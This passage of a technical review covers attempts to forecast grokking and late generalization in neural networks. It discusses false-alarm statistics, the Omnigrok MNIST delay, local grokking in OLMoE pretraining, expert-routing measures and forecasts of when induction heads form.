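The benchmark also shows that making the rule more specific can reduce false alarms but make it less robust to changes in training. For example, the rule could accept only norms between 45 and 60. That range would include the norm at which networks usually settle in ordinary runs of Howe's transformer, but it would exclude the networks that generalized at norms of 105 to 150. Widening the range to include them would also admit stalled runs and copies with inflated norms, and the rule would then depend almost entirely on the content measure.

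The content measure can survive a change in the norm because it tracks what the network has learned, but an extra loss can produce some of the same structure directly. Requiring both conditions removes false alarms that meet only one of them, but the alarm can then miss a run that groks if either condition fails. Howe reports better results for a combined alarm on small language models, but concludes that experimenters must recheck the false-alarm rate after any change in the training recipe.

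Such a check takes more negative runs than most studies have. With no false alarms in n independent runs, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Even if none of the 12 non-grokking runs of Wang and colleagues had triggered a false alarm, a false-alarm rate of up to 22% would have remained plausible. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 non-grokking runs without a false alarm. Howe encountered a similar problem during the project, when a rule was fitted to meet the 5% limit using only one non-grokking run, which made the fit meaningless. The benchmark now requires a minimum number of non-grokking runs.

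## Tests on images and language

Nearly all of these forecasts concern networks that learn small arithmetic tables. They would matter much more if networks trained on images or text also generalized long after fitting their training data. Researchers have found such delays with both kinds of data, but usually with unusual training settings or a looser definition of grokking, and few have tried to forecast them.

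### Producing a delay on handwritten digits

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the best-known grokking delay on images. They trained a three-layer MLP with AdamW on MNIST's handwritten digits, but cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the network's initial weights by a constant α, which was 9 in one experiment. The network quickly fitted the 1,000 images, and its test accuracy improved much later.

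To explain this, they minimized the training loss while holding the weight norm at different values, then measured the test loss of each resulting network. Plotted against the norm, the training loss looks like an L, high at small norms and flat near zero at larger ones. The test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point near some norm w_c. A network that starts well above w_c can fit its training data without coming any closer to w_c, so it generalizes only after something else shrinks the norm. If weight decay does all the shrinking, a network that starts at norm w_0 needs about

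ln(w_0 / w_c) / (ηλ) steps

With η = 0.001, doubling the initial weights adds about 690 steps to the delay when λ = 1 and about 6,900 when λ = 0.1. The experimenter can therefore set the length of the delay by choosing the initial weights and λ.

MNIST is a weak test of ordinary training, because with the usual initial weights and the full training set there is no delay to forecast. Liu and colleagues explain that raw pixels already represent a digit fairly well, so learning better features only decides whether test accuracy is 95% or 100%. In modular arithmetic, a network without the right features can only guess. They concede that enlarging the initial weights "seems a bit artificial". Enlarging them also favors forecasts based on the weight norm, because the experimenter has created the delay by changing that norm.

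They found weaker delays on two other kinds of data, again with small training sets and enlarged initial weights. A network that classified 1,000 film reviews fitted them within 100 steps and began to generalize near step 1,000, but its accuracy rose gradually. In a network that predicted a property of molecules, the test loss dropped sharply near step 10,000. Neither network showed a delay with standard initial weights.

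### A dispute over the MNIST delay

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, argue that the MNIST example is not genuine grokking. They divide a network into an encoder, which turns each input into a list of features, and a readout, the last layer, which turns the features into an answer. To find which part causes low test accuracy, they train a new readout on the same features, using the same training examples. If the new readout does much better on test examples, the features were good and the original readout used them badly.

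In modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity, they report that the features improve slowly throughout the delay, while the readout adapts quickly to the training examples. On MNIST, they report that the features first get worse, which they attribute to the "ill-posed" training setup. The late rise in test accuracy would then be a recovery from this early decline.

If they are right, a signal that predicts the MNIST delay may be detecting this recovery and could fail on arithmetic, where the features improve from the beginning. Their comparison of readouts could also be used to forecast the delay, but it requires test labels.

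### Forecasts on images

On MNIST, Liu and colleagues confirmed that the time to generalize is proportional to 1/λ for weight decays λ between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker weight decay, the networks generalized sooner than this relation predicts, so extrapolating from λ = 1 to λ = 0.01 would overestimate the delay.

They also tested the relation on modular addition and found that some seeds were consistently slow across weight decays. This suggests a way to forecast the delay for individual seeds that takes little compute. If a network groks at step 2,000 with λ = 1, the same initial weights should take about 20,000 steps with λ = 0.1. They say the relation appears to fit each seed well, but they don't report how accurate such a forecast would be.

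Howe scored alarms on MNIST. The forecasting benchmark includes MLPs trained in the Omnigrok manner, and its median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, comes from these runs. On new runs, including some with the norm held at a new value, the median lead was 18,000 steps, above the minimum of 5,200 that Howe had set in advance.

When Howe developed the forecasters on ordinary MNIST runs and tested them on runs with interventions, the weight-norm forecaster's median lead fell to zero, and a forecaster that combined the norm with other signals also failed. The content measure alone still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning. Also requiring the norm to be within a set range gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no runs.

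These MNIST results are much better than those on modular arithmetic, where no forecaster met the 5% limit on false alarms. The traps in the arithmetic set may explain part of the difference. The benchmark also requires only five non-grokking runs in each part of the data, and five runs without a false alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%.

Howe wrote in the grouping study that transfer to natural data was untested. Howe has since listed a manuscript on that question, *Structure Transfers, Exponents Do Not*, in a public code repository. Its title is consistent with the benchmark's finding that fitted thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and MNIST, but the benchmark paper does not include the manuscript's results.

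Wang and colleagues tried their method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They trained eight small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, for five epochs each. None of the networks grokked during these runs, so the experiment can't measure lead time or detection rate. They describe it only as a check that the software runs on a different task.

The CIFAR-10 results indicate that a high residual can be a false alarm, occurring in ordinary image training when there is no grokking to predict. The residual peaked at 0.53 to 0.62, depending on the width and optimizer, compared with an average of about 0.63 in the standard transformers that grokked with λ = 1. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues computed the residual from logits on CIFAR-10 and from log-probabilities on addition.

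### Late generalization in language models

A delay has a more natural explanation in language, because a model can do well on familiar sentences without learning the rules behind them. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get many other sentences right but fail on this one.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that transformers can learn to use the hierarchical structure of sentences when trained far beyond the point at which accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences stops improving. They call this "structural grokking". It differs from grokking on an arithmetic table, where accuracy before grokking stays low even on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data.

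During pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, a large language model processes most of its text only about once. By contrast, a network trained on modular addition or on Xu's SCAN and Dyck tasks fits a small training set and then keeps training on it for thousands of steps. Any claim of grokking in pretraining therefore needs a new definition of memorization.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved checkpoints of OLMoE, an openly available language model with 7 billion weights. They sampled training texts and test questions in mathematics, code, commonsense reasoning and chemistry. They counted a text as memorized from the checkpoint after which its average loss per token (a word or part of a word) stays below a threshold ε and within 0.05 of its value at the last checkpoint.

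They chose ε for each subject so that 20–25% of the sampled texts counted as memorized before the last checkpoint. In a robustness test, they varied ε from 1.5 to 2. The model gives the correct next token a probability of about 22% at a loss of 1.5 and about 14% at a loss of 2, taking the geometric mean over the text. These values are far from the usual threshold of 99% training accuracy. Counting a text as memorized here means only that the model already predicts it almost as well as it will at the end of training.

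A text can count as memorized before the model has read it, if the model has learned enough from similar texts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalization.

To measure generalization, the researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmark questions. They grouped the questions by the checkpoint after which the model answered them correctly, allowing for one later error. They also grouped the training texts by when the model memorized them, then paired groups of questions with groups of texts based on how similar their wording was.

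In all four pairs that Li and colleagues plotted for mathematics, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the matching texts had leveled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. They call this "local grokking" because different groups of data go through it at different times.

### Whether this is the same phenomenon

The jump in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because grouping questions by when their answers become reliably correct makes accuracy in each group jump at about that time. The grouping does not guarantee that the jump comes after memorization, so the delay is still a finding. But Li and colleagues focus on questions that the model answers consistently by the end of training, which leaves out those with a longer delay or none.

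Small improvements in the loss could also cause a late jump. Their definition allows the loss on a memorized text to fall by another 0.05 per token. If the loss on a 100-token answer fell by the same amount per token, the probability of producing that exact answer would rise by a factor of e^5, or about 150. Scores on a benchmark that requires the exact answer could then rise suddenly while the loss looks flat. Howe also mentions jumps caused by the choice of metric as a problem for forecasting.

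The model was learning from all its other texts at the same time, so the pairing does not show that memorizing certain texts led to the later gain on similar questions. As a control, the experimenter could pair the groups at random. If the random pairs showed similar delays, the delay would probably reflect general improvement during pretraining.

The study therefore shows that benchmark performance can improve long after the loss on some texts has leveled off. This resembles grokking, but it doesn't establish that a model first stores its training examples and later replaces them with a general rule, which is what the circuit studies found in modular addition.

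### Following the routes through a model

Li and colleagues looked for an internal signal that follows the improvement. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts. A router in each layer assigns weights to the experts and sends each token through only a few of them. A token's route is the sequence of experts it passes through across the layers.

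The route for a whole text comes from averaging the router's weights over its tokens. In each layer, the route includes the highest-weighted experts, added until their combined weight exceeds 0.7. The distance between two texts is the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one route into the other. If one text uses experts 3, 7 and 2 in successive layers and another uses 3, 5 and 2, the distance is 1 because the routes differ by one substitution.

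Early in pretraining, nearly all texts take the same route, so the distances between routes are small. They grow while the model memorizes individual texts, then shrink as related texts come to share experts. The same distance can occur early in training and again much later, so a single measurement can't show how far training has progressed. The late decline appears between texts on the same subject but not between mathematics and code, which suggests that routes become more similar for related texts rather than for all texts.

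The other measure, pathway consistency, compares the experts that a text uses in neighboring layers. Each expert has a vector that the router uses to select it. Li and colleagues average these vectors in each layer, weighted by how much the text uses each expert, then compute the cosine similarity between neighboring layers. Their formula subtracts this similarity from 1, so smoother routes should score lower, but in their results a higher score means a smoother route. The table uses the convention from their results and gives the Pearson correlation of each measure with benchmark accuracy.

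| Subject | Distance between routes | Consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

Both route measures follow accuracy much more closely than the losses do. They use only training texts and need no fine-tuning, so they could be a low-compute way to monitor a model between benchmark tests.

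Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that simpler routing leads to better generalization. However, their argument applies to a one-layer model whose router stays fixed while its experts learn, so it can't explain the changes in routing that they observed during OLMoE's training.

### Tracking accuracy and forecasting it

Li and colleagues correlate route measures with accuracy at the same checkpoint, and they include only checkpoints after accuracy has begun its sustained rise. By then, an experimenter would already know that generalization had started, so the results give no advance warning.

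The study also has only ten checkpoints, and it drops those before the rise. On commonsense questions, the reported rank correlation of 0.9747 is exactly what five checkpoints would give if two had the same accuracy and the order was otherwise perfect. The correlation of 0.9487 for mathematics and chemistry fits four or five checkpoints.

With so few points, any quantity that steadily rises or falls during training will correlate strongly with rising accuracy. If accuracy never fell over those five checkpoints, the training step would also have a rank correlation of 0.9747 with it. The losses' low correlations don't remove this problem, because the losses did not change steadily over the same period.

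To forecast with route distance, an experimenter would have to use its value at one checkpoint to predict accuracy at a later one, and do so more accurately than by extending the accuracy curve. Testing such a forecast would take several pretraining runs, including some in which the expected ability never appeared. Li and colleagues had one run of one model, so they could not compare forecasts across runs or measure a false-alarm rate.

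### Forecasting induction heads

Howe ran this kind of test on small language models, but for a different transition, the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that copies repeated text. If "Mr Ames" appeared earlier and "Mr" appears again, the head attends to the word that followed the first "Mr" and predicts "Ames". It usually depends on a head in an earlier layer that stores, at each token's position, which token came before it. Howe used this previous-token head as the precursor.

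In the main experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the seed. Howe counted induction as emerged when the loss on repeated text was at least 2 lower than without copying, which means the model gave the correct tokens about seven times the probability. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor passed its threshold 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median lead of 975.

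Howe could predict timing from this precursor much better than Sivasankar could from neuron synchronization. Emergence times varied by 1,750 steps, while the precursor's lead varied by only 300, so adding 975 steps to the precursor's time was more accurate than always predicting the average emergence time. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but gave only 50 steps of warning.

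Howe also trained networks that could not develop induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The precursor gave no false alarms on these networks. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful even without copying, and the precursor gave false alarms on all ten blocked runs. Requiring an early improvement in copying at the same time eliminated these false alarms.

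The fixed lead of 975 steps did not survive every change in settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the lead about 2.3 times as long. In 80 runs with various settings, however, the precursor appeared at a median of 84% of the time to emergence, with a range of 74% to 90%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed lead with

T_emergence ≈ 1.19 · T_precursor

The rules passed three blind tests, for which Howe fixed every constant before training the new runs.

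| Change in the new runs | Rule | Emergence within the forecast interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network and less repetition | Fixed lead | 10 of 10 |
| New artificial language | Fixed lead | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate | Proportional lead | 5 of 5 |

The proportional rule covers more settings but is less precise. Its interval runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's time. If the precursor appears at step 5,500, the rule forecasts emergence between about steps 6,100 and 7,500. That interval is almost as wide as the range of emergence times in the main experiment, and more than four times as wide as the fixed rule's interval of 300 steps. The proportional rule's five successes out of five are therefore less impressive than the fixed rule's ten out of ten.

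Induction heads form without the long plateau that defines grokking. The model has no memorized training set, and its training loss falls as copying emerges. Howe's results therefore don't show that anyone can forecast a grokking delay in a language model. They do support the scoring method, which uses blocked runs, a fixed rule and new settings. They also suggest that a precursor works best when researchers already know which circuit has to form first.

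Larger models are harder to test in this way. Howe found that the precursor appeared before induction in three families of public models. But the five sets of Pythia checkpoints include only one run per configuration, and all developed induction after about 2.1 billion tokens of text, so they can't show whether the precursor predicts differences between runs. Developers of the largest models have the same problem, because they usually have a single run and no blocked version of it for measuring false alarms.
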